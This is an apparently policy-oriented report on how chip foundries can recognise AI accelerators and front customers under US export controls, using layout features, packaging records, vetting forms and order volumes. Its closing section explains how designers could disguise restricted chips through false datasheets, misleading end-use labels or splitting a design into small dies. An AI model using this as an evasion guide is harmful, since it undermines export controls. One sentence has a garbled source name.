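Few companies publish detailed accelerator layouts, but researchers have published one for Occamy, an experimental processor with two dies, each with its own stack of HBM2E. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) gives each die's area as 73 square millimetres. The HBM interface takes up 25% of that, or about 18 square millimetres, compared with 39% for the processor cores and their local memory.

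HBM contacts are also distinctively close together. In the early HBM standards they are about 55 micrometres apart, while the ordinary solder bumps under a processor are usually at least 130 micrometres apart, so an HBM interface has more than five times as many contacts in the same area. The processor and the memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with fine wiring that connects them. *Occamy* (2025) reports that the HBM wires on its interposer are 2.5 micrometres wide and less than 4.9 millimetres long, and that they fill nearly all the available space where they are densest.

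JEDEC fixes the pattern of contacts on the memory but not on the processor. The processor's contacts usually follow the same order anyway, because the wires are packed so tightly that there is little room to cross them. A foundry's software could search the top layers of the design file for a field of closely spaced contacts several millimetres long at the edge of the die. This geometric search is much like the design-rule checks the foundry already runs, and it doesn't require a netlist. As a second check, the foundry could count the repeated circuits beneath the contacts, since they repeat once for each memory channel. HBM3 has 16 channels and HBM4 has 32.

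Many designers buy the memory controller and the interface circuits, as Occamy's designers did from Rambus. The supplier's tag may identify the block, so the foundry may not need to search for it.

A designer can't easily make a memory interface small enough for the foundry to overlook, even for slower memory, because the contacts need space. *Enhanced LPDDR4X PHY in 12 nm FinFET* (2025) describes an interface of only 2.89 square millimetres for the type of memory used in phones, and its size depends on the number of contact pads, not on the circuits under them.

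Counting the blocks gives the maximum number of stacks the die can use, but the product may have fewer. Nvidia's A100 and H100 dies each have interfaces for six stacks, and most versions use five. The memory generation may also be uncertain. I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations* reports that one controller can work with both HBM3 and HBM4, although they need different interposers.

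The foundry can also infer from an HBM interface what kind of company must package the die. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that HBM can be connected to the processor only through advanced packaging of this kind, and that a shortage of packaging capacity has repeatedly limited accelerator production. If the customer names a packaging company that cannot do this work, the foundry has good reason to ask where the dies are really going.

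### HBM as a sign of an AI chip

Five of the fifteen chips in the earlier comparison use HBM, and all five are data-centre accelerators. But a foundry that used HBM as a test of legal status would catch only three of the seven controlled chips, missing Tesla's D1, Nvidia's L4, Groq's first chip and Alibaba's Hanguang 800. It would also stop two of the eight uncontrolled chips.

That comparison also makes false alarms look rarer than they are, because it leaves out several kinds of chip that use HBM for other purposes:

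- **Server and supercomputer processors.** Fujitsu's A64FX, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process for the Fugaku supercomputer, has four stacks of HBM2 and a TPP of about 216. AMD makes a server processor with HBM3 for Microsoft's cloud service. Occamy performs 768 billion 64-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 49, or 1% of the main threshold.
- **Network chips.** Broadcom's Jericho 4, introduced in 2025, uses HBM to hold data while it waits for a busy connection.
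- **Programmable chips.** AMD sells a version of its Versal chip with HBM, which can process radar signals, financial data or a neural network.
- **Parts of the memory itself.** TSMC makes the logic die at the bottom of SK Hynix's HBM4 stacks. This die contains the memory's end of the interface and is not a processor.

A foundry could rule out most of these as accelerators by also checking for a large array of multipliers. The network chip and the memory's logic die don't have one, and the A64FX has far fewer multipliers than an accelerator of similar size. The programmable chip is harder to judge, because its multipliers can serve many purposes.

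Misses are a bigger problem, because other circuits in the layout cannot make up for a missing interface. Some designers keep the data on the die, as Groq did with its first chip. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes the newer Groq LPX, which divides a language model among many chips so that each chip's share fits in its on-chip memory. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, also relies on on-chip memory.

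Other AI chips use cheaper memory than HBM. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has 96 gigabytes of graphics memory and a TPP of about 8,000, well above the main threshold. Qualcomm's AI200, a data-centre accelerator announced in 2025, has 768 gigabytes of mobile memory on each card. Such designs may become more common. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* finds that HBM is getting more expensive per unit of capacity and bandwidth, while ordinary memory is getting cheaper on both measures.

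An accelerator can also use HBM without having the interface on the die that does the arithmetic. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies stacked on four base dies, which contain the memory interfaces. Each compute die has a TPP of about 2,600, but a foundry that received only its design file would find no HBM interface. *Beyond Host-Side Control* explores moving the interface to the logic die at the bottom of the memory stack instead. The processor would then need only a link to that die, which would take up about 3.1 millimetres of the processor's edge instead of 8. If designers adopt this arrangement, the HBM interface, the most recognizable block on an accelerator, will no longer appear in the processor's layout.

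The Bureau of Industry and Security counts memory as HBM if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the stack or package, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard. By this measure, an HBM2E stack like Occamy's delivers about 3.7 and a fast graphics memory chip about 0.8. A foundry searching for the standard contacts might miss a non-standard stack, but the company that mounts the stack beside the processor would notice it.

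### Links between dies

A die-to-die link can look like a memory interface because both have many closely spaced contacts at the edge of the die, but the circuits behind the contacts differ. A die-to-die link usually has equal numbers of separate lanes for sending and receiving, while HBM's data wires carry signals both ways. On Occamy, the link takes up 11% of each die, or about 8 square millimetres. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes it as having a wide part for bulk data and a narrow part for control messages. Each of the link's interface blocks has eight lanes in each direction.

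An industry standard called UCIe makes some of these links easier to recognize. It calls for contacts 25 to 55 micrometres apart if the dies share an interposer, and 100 to 130 micrometres apart if they sit on an ordinary package base. Many large companies use links of their own design, which a foundry would have to identify from the circuits or from the customer's earlier chips.

A foundry can learn about a product from such a link months before the public does. When Apple introduced the M1 Max in October 2021, it did not mention the connector along one edge of the die, which TSMC already had in its design file. The following March, Apple announced the M1 Ultra, which joins two M1 Max dies through that connector.

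The file could not have shown how many M1 Max dies Apple would sell on their own and how many in pairs. The uncertainty is greater for AMD's processors. In one recent generation, AMD put one or two copies of a processor die in its desktop chips and up to twelve copies of the same die in its server chips. A link also doesn't show what the other die is. It may be a second processor, a memory controller or a chip that handles network traffic.

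Die-to-die links are poor evidence that a chip is for AI, but they are a good reason for the foundry to ask about the package. The absence of a link doesn't rule out a shared package, because two dies in the same package can communicate through the slower connections normally used between packages. Since November 2026, TSMC has treated both HBM and advanced packaging as grounds for refusing orders from affected Chinese designers, even on much older nodes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

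### Two dies in one package

Suppose a foundry makes a 250-square-millimetre die on a 7 nm process. The die has 31,250 16-bit multiply-accumulate units and runs at 1.5 GHz, for a TPP of 1,500. That is below every threshold in entry 3A090, so the entry doesn't cover the die even if the designer sells it for data centres. The table shows what happens when a packaging company combines several of these dies. Its approximated transistor counts assume 91 million transistors per square millimetre.

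| Dies in package | TPP | Performance density | Approximated transistors | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 6.0 | 22.75 billion | Outside the entry |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6.0 | 45.5 billion | Main control, if for data centres |
| 4 | 6,000 | 6.0 | 91 billion | Main control, whatever the use |

Adding an identical die doubles both the TPP and the logic area, so performance density stays the same. The single die already exceeded the density limit of 5.92, but the limit did not apply while TPP was below 1,600. The second die raises the total TPP to at least 1,600, so the limit applies even though the silicon and clock rate have not changed.

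In all three cases, the foundry measures the die correctly but can't tell from the measurements which package the customer plans to build. This is why BIS applies the transistor limit to the whole package. Splitting a design into smaller dies helps a dishonest customer only if the company attesting to the transistor count is wrong or lying about what the package will contain, or if someone else joins the dies later. 이 reports that the November 2026 rule was intended to stop Chinese-funded companies from using front companies in Southeast Asia to split designs below the limit and order the dies from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

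### Who sees the finished package

What a foundry can find out about the package depends on where the dies go next:

| Arrangement | Number of dies | Memory | Dies from other foundries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry packages the dies | Foundry sees it | Foundry sees it | Foundry sees them, but may need details from their maker |
| An approved company packages them | Packaging company sees it | Packaging company sees it | Packaging company sees them |
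| Wafers go to an unknown packager | Foundry has only the customer's word | Foundry has only the customer's word | Foundry may not know they exist |

A foundry that does its own packaging knows the most about the finished package, because it mounts every die and memory stack and already knows the area and process node of the dies it made. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts the foundry's statement of the transistor count if the packaging takes place outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The bureau reasoned that such a foundry would know "definitively" whether the package exceeded the transistor limit.

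When an approved company does the packaging, it needs the foundry to confirm the process node, so no single party starts with all the information. If the dies come from two foundries, neither can calculate the package's total transistor count alone. The January 2025 list has 24 approved companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that only the company that assembles a package can check its transistor count. Yet BIS's rules allow testing companies onto the list, and some on it, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, mainly do testing.

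The location of the packaging plant is another weak point. BIS requires a foundry's own packaging to take place outside the embargoed countries, but it sets no such condition for approved packaging companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that the rule doesn't say whether approval extends to a company's subsidiaries. It asked BIS to accept a statement from the approved parent company when a plant in an embargoed country does the packaging. A parent with good records could give an accurate statement, but the parent would be relying on reports from its local staff, and the finished chips would already be in a country the controls are meant to keep them out of.

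If a foundry ships wafers to a packager it doesn't know, it may have only a shipping address and the customer's description of the product. It can't use the transistor test, because nobody BIS trusts has attested to the package. But it can still rely on a datasheet if the designer is approved, since BIS in effect accepts confidence in the designer in place of knowledge of the package.

### Attesting to a package that does not exist yet

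The approved packaging company has to state the transistor count before the foundry ships the dies to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that this is impossible. The statement must cover the "final packaged IC", but at that point the company has only a plan for the package and no dies to examine, and it needs technical details from the foundry to understand the plan. The association asked BIS to let foundries ship to approved packaging companies without this statement.

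BIS gave reasons for trusting these companies but did not address the timing. It had reviewed each one individually, using public and government information, and judged that they would report a package's contents accurately. The companies also have a reason to be careful, since BIS can suspend them or remove them from the list. These points all concern honesty, but an honest company can still be wrong about a package it hasn't built, especially if the customer changes the order.

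The association is right about the wording, but the problem is smaller in practice than it suggests. The packaging company usually has to order the interposer or package base before the wafers arrive. Die positions on it are fixed, so the drawings show how many dies each package will hold. Once the foundry has supplied each die's area and process node, the company can calculate the approximated count by simple multiplication. A statement based on the plan can be accurate if the company follows it.

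Dropping the statement would leave some checks in place, because the presumption also applies to packaging companies. An approved company would still have to establish the count or get a licence before exporting the finished package. But the foundry would have shipped the dies with no record of their intended use, which would make it harder to show later that the customer had changed its plans.

It would be better to ask the packaging company for two statements, one describing the planned package before the foundry ships the dies and one confirming the actual contents before the packaging company exports the product. The company could also report how many packages it made. If a foundry sent 10,000 working dies for a single-die product, the packaging company should produce nearly 10,000 packages, with failures accounting for the difference. If it produced only 5,000, it might have put two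 dies in each package or sent half the dies somewhere else.

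## Orders, ownership and payment: recognizing a front customer

When the number of packages doesn't match the number of dies, the foundry has to ask who the customer really is and why it wants so many chips. It can find part of the answer in its own business records. A front customer has to tell a consistent story to salespeople, lawyers, engineers and accountants, often for more than a year, and the foundry can check much of that story without opening the design file.

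A new customer starts by describing its product and choosing a process node. It usually orders a few prototypes, tests them and corrects its mistakes before ordering production wafers. It also forecasts its demand so that the foundry can reserve capacity. By the time the first large batch ships, the foundry knows where the wafers are going and whose bank account paid for them. Its engineers have also spent months dealing with the customer's engineers.

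Some signs of a front customer are hard to hide. If the customer's engineers can't explain their own design, or need a day to answer simple questions, somebody else may have designed the chip. A first order for thousands of wafers with no prototypes suggests that the design has already worked somewhere else. But both signs can have innocent explanations. An experienced designer may skip prototypes when making a small change to an existing chip, and a company may order through a design-services firm, as Phytium did. The firm's engineers then answer the foundry's questions, and the foundry's records may list the firm as the customer, payer and recipient.

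### What customers declare

Foundries also ask customers to declare the end use in writing. One example is Georgia Tech's *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication* (September 2024), which researchers complete for each design and the university's export office reviews. Several questions concern products made by "GF", evidently the foundry GlobalFoundries.

The first question asks for a brief description of the product and its final end use, and offers "baseband for mobile phone" as a model answer. Later questions ask about weapons, military applications, encryption, the end user and the destination. The design file can confirm only some of the answers:

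| Subject of the question | What the design file can confirm | Where else the foundry could look |
|---|---|---|
| Product and end use | The general type of circuit | The customer's other products and its buyers |
| Power and frequency of a radio amplifier | Much of it, through simulation | Measurements from a prototype |
| Encryption | Whether there are dedicated encryption circuits | The datasheet |
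| Export classification | Part of it, such as the number of multipliers | Performance tests on a sample |
| Military or weapons use | Almost nothing | The customer's owners and clients |
| End user and destination | Nothing | Sales contracts and shipping records |
| Sales to Huawei or certain other listed companies | Nothing, unless the design matches an earlier one | Ownership records and the customer's staff |

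The form requires much more detail about radio amplifiers than about AI chips. For certain amplifiers, the customer must give the peak power, the frequency range and sometimes a graph. For an AI chip, the customer must give the export classification and answer yes or no to a long question about entry 3A090, but doesn't have to give the TPP, clock rate or amount of memory. Because the question combines the chip's classification with its links to China, a customer with a restricted chip can truthfully answer no if the chip has no such links.

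Several questions concern whether the customer has "knowledge" that the product will reach a listed company. US export rules define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which investigators can infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A signed answer therefore has some legal value even if the foundry can't verify it, because it shows that the foundry asked and makes a lie easier to prosecute. That legal risk matters much more to a university than to a company whose owners plan to abandon it once the chips arrive.

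### The vetting form

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. A "yes" that the foundry can't resolve counts as a red flag. None of the questions is about a technical property of the chip.

The first few questions are about whether the company is real. They cover whether it has a website, whether its telephone code matches its address, and whether its email addresses use its own domain name. A front customer can quickly fix all of these. Another question, whether the website's IP address is in a different region from the office, will also flag many honest companies, because a small Taiwanese designer may well rent web space from an American cloud company. A front customer will find it harder to hide a conflict between public records and what it says about its business. A company that claims to have 300 engineers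 but reports six employees to the tax authorities needs to explain the difference.

The form also includes a question about whether the order is too large for the company. The foundry can compare the cost of the wafers with the company's accounts, and check whether the number of chips is plausible given its sales staff and known buyers. A young company may legitimately place an order far beyond its past revenue if it has a large investor or a contract with a big buyer, but it should be able to provide documents showing this.

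The foundry can also check whether the stated end use fits the customer's business. A maker of AI accelerators needs programmers as well as circuit designers, because nobody can use the chip without a compiler and drivers. If the customer has no software staff, the foundry should ask who is writing the software.

Overpayment is a classic sign of smuggling, but a foundry can't look up the market price of a custom chip, so it can only compare the customer's terms with those it gives other customers for the same node and volume. A buyer who accepts the first quote and pays in full up front may be spending someone else's money. When capacity is short, though, honest customers also pay extra to get their wafers sooner.

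Bank records can show whether money comes from a company in a third country that has no other part in the deal. Large groups often pay their bills through a foreign finance subsidiary, so the foundry should ask for evidence that the payer and the customer belong to the same group. If they don't, the payer may be the real customer.

The form also treats a freight forwarder as a suspicious final destination, since a forwarder only moves goods for other people. This is an even stronger sign for a foundry than for a seller of finished chips, because wafers have to go to one of the few companies that can cut, package and test them.

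The form is compulsory only for "authorized" designers, which are headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information for the foundry's reports. The rule's text is narrower than CSIS's description of the form as a requirement for all of a foundry's design customers. Designers could originally keep this status until 13 April 2026 without applying for full approval, and BIS (2026) extended the date to 31 December.

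The foundry sends the completed form to the bureau in a quarterly report, along with the name and quantity of each controlled or presumed-controlled chip it has sold to the designer. The report is due about a month after the quarter ends, so the bureau may learn of a shipment up to four months later, too late to stop the first batch. But the bureau receives reports from every foundry the rule covers, so it could add up orders that a customer splits between two foundries, which neither foundry could do alone.

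### Checking the volume

A foundry can estimate how many dies a customer will receive from the size of the wafer and the size of the die:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 600 square millimetres on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 118 − 27, or about 90 dies. It leaves out the narrow gaps where the saw cuts.

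An order for 10,000 wafers would therefore produce about 900,000 dies, some of them defective. A simple estimate of the share with no defects is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a mature advanced process, about 55% of the dies would have no defects. The customer would get about 500,000 perfect dies, plus any defective ones it could sell with the faulty blocks switched off.

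The foundry can compare that number with the market for the declared product. The market sizes below are rough, but an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough for this comparison.

| Declared product | Approximate world market | What 500,000 dies would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Processor for hospital CT scanners, one per scanner | 30,000 scanners a year | About 17 years' supply for the whole world |
| Server processor | 25 million a year | 2% of the market |
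| Driver-assistance processor, one per car | 90 million vehicles a year | Enough for 0.6% of new vehicles |

The first story is absurd. The second is possible for an established company, but a newcomer claiming 2% of the world market should be able to name its buyers. The third is believable, and the layout would fit it, because a driver-assistance chip needs a large array of multipliers. That makes it a good cover story, so the foundry would have to ask for a contract with a car maker and evidence that the chip is going through the industry's reliability tests.

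Cost provides another check. The figures for Sophgo's order implied a price of about $9,700 per 7 nm wafer. At that price, 10,000 wafers would cost nearly $100 million, and each perfect die would cost about $200 before packaging. A company would lose money putting that die in a $100 home router. The foundry can also ask how a company with little capital plans to pay.

A patient customer can get around these checks by starting with small orders, or by dividing a large one among several companies. The foundry should add up the wafers ordered for similar designs, even across different customers. It should also repeat the calculation whenever a customer raises its forecast, because the number of dies that made sense for the product in the first year may not in the third.

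### PowerAIR and other dropped customers

PowerAIR, the Singapore company that the United States put on the Entity List along with Sophgo in January 2025, looked much more like the kind of customer the form describes. TSMC cut ties with the company after reviewing its own clients, according to three unnamed sources cited in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Che, 2025). TSMC conducted the review because its die had been found in a Huawei processor.

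Singapore's business registry listed PowerAIR as incorporated in September 2023, with engineering design and consultancy as its main activities. Its registered office was in a downtown skyscraper. Che found no official website, public telephone number or email address. The missing website alone would have produced a "yes" on the vetting form. "Engineering design and consultancy" could fit almost any chip, so TSMC would have learned little from the registry entry about whether the order made sense.

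PowerAIR's age is more informative. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reports that on 11 October 2024 TSMC discovered the diversion of chips that reporters later linked to Sophgo. PowerAIR was then about 13 months old. A new company usually needs two years or more to design an advanced processor, and the foundry needs months to make it. If PowerAIR had ordered such a chip by then, it probably got most of the design from someone else.

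But nobody has published what PowerAIR ordered, how many wafers it received or who owned it. TSMC and Huawei did not respond to questions. A report by Lee and Hsiao in the trade publication Digitimes relies on the original story and other outlets, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Entity List decision shows that US officials also had concerns about the company, which makes the account more credible, but it doesn't show that PowerAIR's chips reached Huawei.

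Sophgo would have been harder to catch. It was an active chip designer that developed its own AI processors and had a large office in a Beijing technology park, so its website, staff and stated business would all have looked right. An established company therefore makes a better front than a new one, and the foundry has to question the particular order. The vetting form would not have been compulsory for either company, because authorized designers cannot be headquartered in China or Singapore.

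Since 19 November 2026, a delivery address in Singapore has also mattered more legally. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced computing items to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Some recipients with US headquarters are exempt.

In the public cases where a foundry dropped a customer over suspected diversion or military use, the first warning came from outside the foundry. For Phytium it was the US government's decision to list the company, and for Sophgo and PowerAIR it was the teardown. Something similar happened with finished chips. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The investigation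 was still open in November 2026.

A foundry that turns away a suspicious customer at the first meeting has no reason to announce it, so the public hears mostly about the times when foundries' own checks failed. These cases therefore don't prove that the checks never work.

### Why most alerts are false

Most customers flagged by even a good screening system will be honest, because front customers are rare. Suppose a foundry receives 2,000 designs a year, of which five are disguised AI chips. Its system detects 90% of the disguised designs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will catch four or five disguised designs but also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about 4% of its alerts will be correct.

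The foundry can improve on this by running a second test on the flagged designs, or by testing only the riskiest designs. The table is based on the assumptions that the second test is as accurate as the first, that the two tests' errors are unrelated, and that all five disguised designs are among 100 large, advanced-node designs from new customers.

| Screening | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
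|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all 2,000 designs | 4.5 | 99.8 | 4% |
| A second test on the designs the first one flagged | 4.1 | 5.0 | 45% |
| One test on the 100 riskiest designs | 4.5 | 4.8 | 49% |

In practice, different tests often make the same mistakes. An honest start-up may have few employees, a foreign investor who pays its bills and an order much larger than its past sales. It would fail several of the vetting questions just because it is new. A second test is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence. If the customer's ownership looks suspicious, the foundry could count the multipliers in the design or ask for a sample to measure.

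The length of the vetting form adds to the problem. If an honest customer had a 5% chance of a "yes" on each of the 21 questions, and the answers were independent, about 66% of honest customers would get at least one "yes". This is why the form has a space for the foundry to explain how it resolved each one. These explanations are more useful than the score if someone checks them.

Investigating a hundred false alarms a year is feasible. At 20 hours each, 104 investigations would take about 2,080 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. TSMC had 522 customers in 2024 and made nearly 12,000 different products for them, so it could look closely at every new customer that wanted a large die on an advanced node. But it could not afford to refuse a hundred honest orders to stop five dishonest ones. A foundry should therefore respond to an alert by asking questions, and refuse the order only if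 the answers are poor.

### What a foundry gains by asking

A foundry loses money when it turns down an order. Che cites a forecast that TSMC's sales to mainland China would reach $10.4 billion in 2024, or 12% of its revenue. Most of that business was lawful, and a foundry that questions its Chinese customers too aggressively may lose the honest ones as well. One of Che's sources said TSMC's tighter checks had already affected the Chinese AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex.

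The threat of a fine gives the foundry a reason to refuse an order, but it may not outweigh the lost profit if the foundry only suspects that the customer is a front. Suppose an order is worth $100 million. At TSMC's 2024 gross margin of about 56%, the foundry would make a gross profit of $56 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the order, or $200 million. A foundry that knows the customer is a front would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine were above 28%. But if it sees only a 10% chance that the customer is a front, its expected fine is at most $20 million, less than the $56 million it would give up by refusing.

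This calculation leaves out criminal charges, damage to the foundry's reputation and the possible loss of US equipment, any of which could cost a company like TSMC far more than a fine. It also leaves out the option of investigating before accepting or refusing the order. A few days of investigation cost very little compared with either sum, so even a foundry that cares only about money should investigate.

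Commerce and Justice describe an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, though they don't give the totals. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Larger fines make foundries more careful but don't help them identify which customers are lying.

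Even a careful foundry may not be able to learn from ownership records who controls a customer. Singapore's central register of the people who control companies is open to law enforcement but not to the public, and a company there can appoint a local nominee as a director. A foundry can require a customer to disclose its owners as a condition of the contract, but it still has to trust the documents it receives, and there may be no document showing that a listed owner holds shares on someone else's behalf.

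A designer may also want to keep its buyers' names confidential from a foundry that works for its competitors. It could instead give the names to an outside auditor, who would check them against the relevant lists and tell the foundry only whether there was a problem. Competing foundries have legal and commercial reasons not to share their suspicions about customers, so a company that one foundry has dropped may try another.

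TSMC still argues that it has a limited view of who uses the finished chips, but it has changed its account of who might divert them. In its 2024 annual report, as quoted by the Taipei Times, the company attributed the risk of diverted shipments to "business partners and third parties". In its 2025 report, the latest available, TSMC says its own customers may be responsible.

That change matters because TSMC can see far more of its customers than of the companies further down the chain. TSMC's argument is sound for a chip that an honest designer sells to a distributor and that changes hands twice more before reaching a military laboratory, but it is weaker when the customer is itself a front. TSMC then has the contract, payments, forecasts and delivery address, and it can refuse to start the wafers until the customer explains these details.

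## How a designer could disguise a chip

A customer with a real office, real engineers and a believable market may still mislead the foundry about the chip. For example, it can understate the chip's speed or hide a plan to join several modest dies into a powerful product. But honest designers also weaken chips and split them into several dies, often because of export rules, so a foundry can't assume that every odd-looking design is deceptive.

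### Redesigning a chip to fit the rules

A company may lawfully design a chip to fall just below a threshold. The main AI control in the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing performance of its A100, slowed the connections and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did much the same with the H100 and called that version the H800.

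The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains that BIS dropped the connection limit in October 2023 and added the performance-density threshold. US officials said the density threshold would catch the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the connection limit would have been enough to catch them, since the A800's TPP is 4,992. Nvidia then openly made the H20 and AMD the MI308, which Asia Times describes as explicitly engineered to comply. The US government restricted both chips in April 2025.

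Two Shanghai companies, MetaX and Enflame, also submitted downgraded chip designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with US restrictions, Reuters reported (Potkin, 2024, *Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say*). MetaX's weaker chip was the C280, and by June 2024 the company had run out of its best one, the C500. The companies had little choice of manufacturer because SMIC was the only Chinese foundry that could make advanced AI chips in large numbers, and it had reserved that capacity for Huawei until shortly before the report.

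The details about MetaX and Enflame come from two unnamed people. Neither company answered Reuters, and TSMC would not discuss individual customers. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) summarizes the Reuters report without adding confirmation. Potkin's sources did not explain how the companies had weakened their designs, but they described an attempt to comply with the rules, not to deceive TSMC. This route stayed open for some time. The Straits Times reports that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, and that TSMC could itself check whether certain Chinese designs fell outside the controls.

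### Biren's missing link

The Chinese start-up Biren is a harder case. TSMC made its dies on a 7 nm process, and Biren sold them singly as the BR104 and in pairs as the BR100. Peddie's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* reports that the BR100 has 77 billion transistors and HBM. The BR100's advertised 8-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 16,400, more than three times the limit, so it could fall outside the 2022 rule only if its connections were slow enough.

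SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reports that the BR100 originally had eight external links of 64 gigabytes a second each, plus a 128-gigabyte-a-second connection to the server, for a total of 640. After the rule came out, Biren changed its published specifications to seven links, lowering the total to 576. TechNode (2022), citing the Financial Times, gives the same two figures and adds that Biren and Alibaba were redesigning chips and that Biren hoped TSMC would make the new ones.

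Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported on 25 October, citing one person familiar with the matter, that TSMC had suspended Biren's production although it had not decided whether the chips exceeded the threshold. TSMC was worried by public information that they outperformed Nvidia's A100, which the United States had just barred from China. Biren had already concluded that the rule did not cover its chips.

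There were several ways to calculate the transfer rate, as an unnamed Biren engineer quoted by TechNode said. Each die also has a link of 896 gigabytes a second to its twin in the same package. If that link counted, the BR100 would exceed 600 gigabytes a second no matter how many external links Biren removed. The same link is present but inactive on the BR104. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rule did not make clear whether the limit applied to dies or packages, or whether inactive circuits counted.

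SemiAnalysis concluded that Biren was clearly trying to evade the sanctions, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests, because Biren was using the same connection limit that Nvidia used for the A800. The seven-link BR100 was a lawful redesign if Biren had permanently disabled the eighth link and if the rule ignored the link inside the package. SemiAnalysis also made the more useful point that the US government had no way to check whether the eighth link was really off.

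TSMC would have had the same difficulty. If Biren's engineers had deleted the link from the design, TSMC could have seen that it was missing from the new file. If they planned to disable it after manufacture, the file would have been identical to the old one, whether or not they also planned to switch the link back on in China. An honest designer can prove good faith by deleting the circuits, but then it has to pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers. Nvidia instead reused the H100 die for its H20.

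In October 2023, the United States dropped the connection limit, so the number of links no longer mattered. It put Biren on the Entity List the same month, according to TechPowerUp.

### False performance figures

The easiest disguise is a false number on a datasheet, because the designer changes nothing on the silicon and loses no performance. The designer takes a legal risk, but that may not deter a company that exists only to place one order. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that the risk of designers misrepresenting chips to foundries was "not hypothetical", and by then it knew of the dies TSMC had made for Sophgo.

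If a designer understates the clock speed, its documents are worthless as evidence, but the design file is still accurate and limits how far the designer can lie. A die with 100,000 16-bit multiply-accumulate units would have to run at about 0.47 GHz to have a TPP of 1,500. A designer who claimed that speed would need to explain why it was paying for an advanced process to make such a slow chip. Claiming 1.4 GHz for a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz would be much safer, and may be enough to put a chip that is close to the threshold under it.

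The designer's marketing can also expose a lie about the chip's clock rate. Buyers and investors want to know how fast the chip is, and TSMC worried about Biren because of its public reputation for speed. A front customer with a single secret buyer avoids this problem because it doesn't have to advertise. Whoever tests the finished chips will usually learn their real clock rate too, but the designer can choose a testing company that won't tell the foundry.

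### A different product on the label

A designer can give accurate performance figures but lie about what the chip is for. The stated purpose affects a chip's legal status mainly when its TPP is below 4,800, so a designer relying on this lie has to accept less than a third of the H100's TPP.

Evidence of a chip's market comes mostly from documents. For a licence exception that covers some of these chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) tell exporters to send a datasheet or similar document showing whether the chip is for data centres or consumers. The designer usually writes that document. The bureau also asks for the quantity, end user and expected use, and warns that any of these can lead it to require a licence.

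The foundry can look for circuits that the declared product would need. A games chip should have display outputs, and a chip for driver assistance should have camera inputs and circuits that detect faults while the car is moving. If these are missing, the customer's story is probably false. A careful designer could include them, using a small part of the die, and could even sell a few games cards. Even a die that fully matches the declared product may end up in a server. Nvidia, for example, openly uses the RTX 4070's die in the L4, a server card. The foundry would then have to rely on the size of the order and the identity of the buyers.

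### Small dies that somebody joins later

Dividing a chip into smaller dies makes each die look harmless but doesn't change the legal status of the finished product. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters have had to calculate total processing performance (TPP) at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, since the first rule in October 2022. The designer therefore has to hide the real packaging plan from the foundry.

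Dividing a chip into smaller dies reduces its efficiency less than one might expect. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes Ogopogo, a proposed processor with four 112-square-millimetre dies on a 7 nm process. The researchers estimate that it would do 24% less 64-bit arithmetic per square millimetre of computing circuits than Nvidia's B200, which has much larger dies and is made on a newer process. Per square millimetre of total die area, the gap is only about 8%. The comparison favours Ogopogo, because Nvidia designed the B200 mainly for arithmetic on much shorter numbers, but it still suggests that small dies don't have to be inefficient.

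Small dies also waste less silicon. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 55% of 600-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with about 86% of 150-square-millimetre dies. Even if links between the small dies took up 11% of their area, as on the experimental Occamy processor, a wafer would yield about 40% more usable silicon. Designers who can switch off faulty blocks gain less, and dividing a chip requires more complicated and expensive packaging. But the savings are large enough that many honest companies divide their chips, so a dishonest one can give the same reason.

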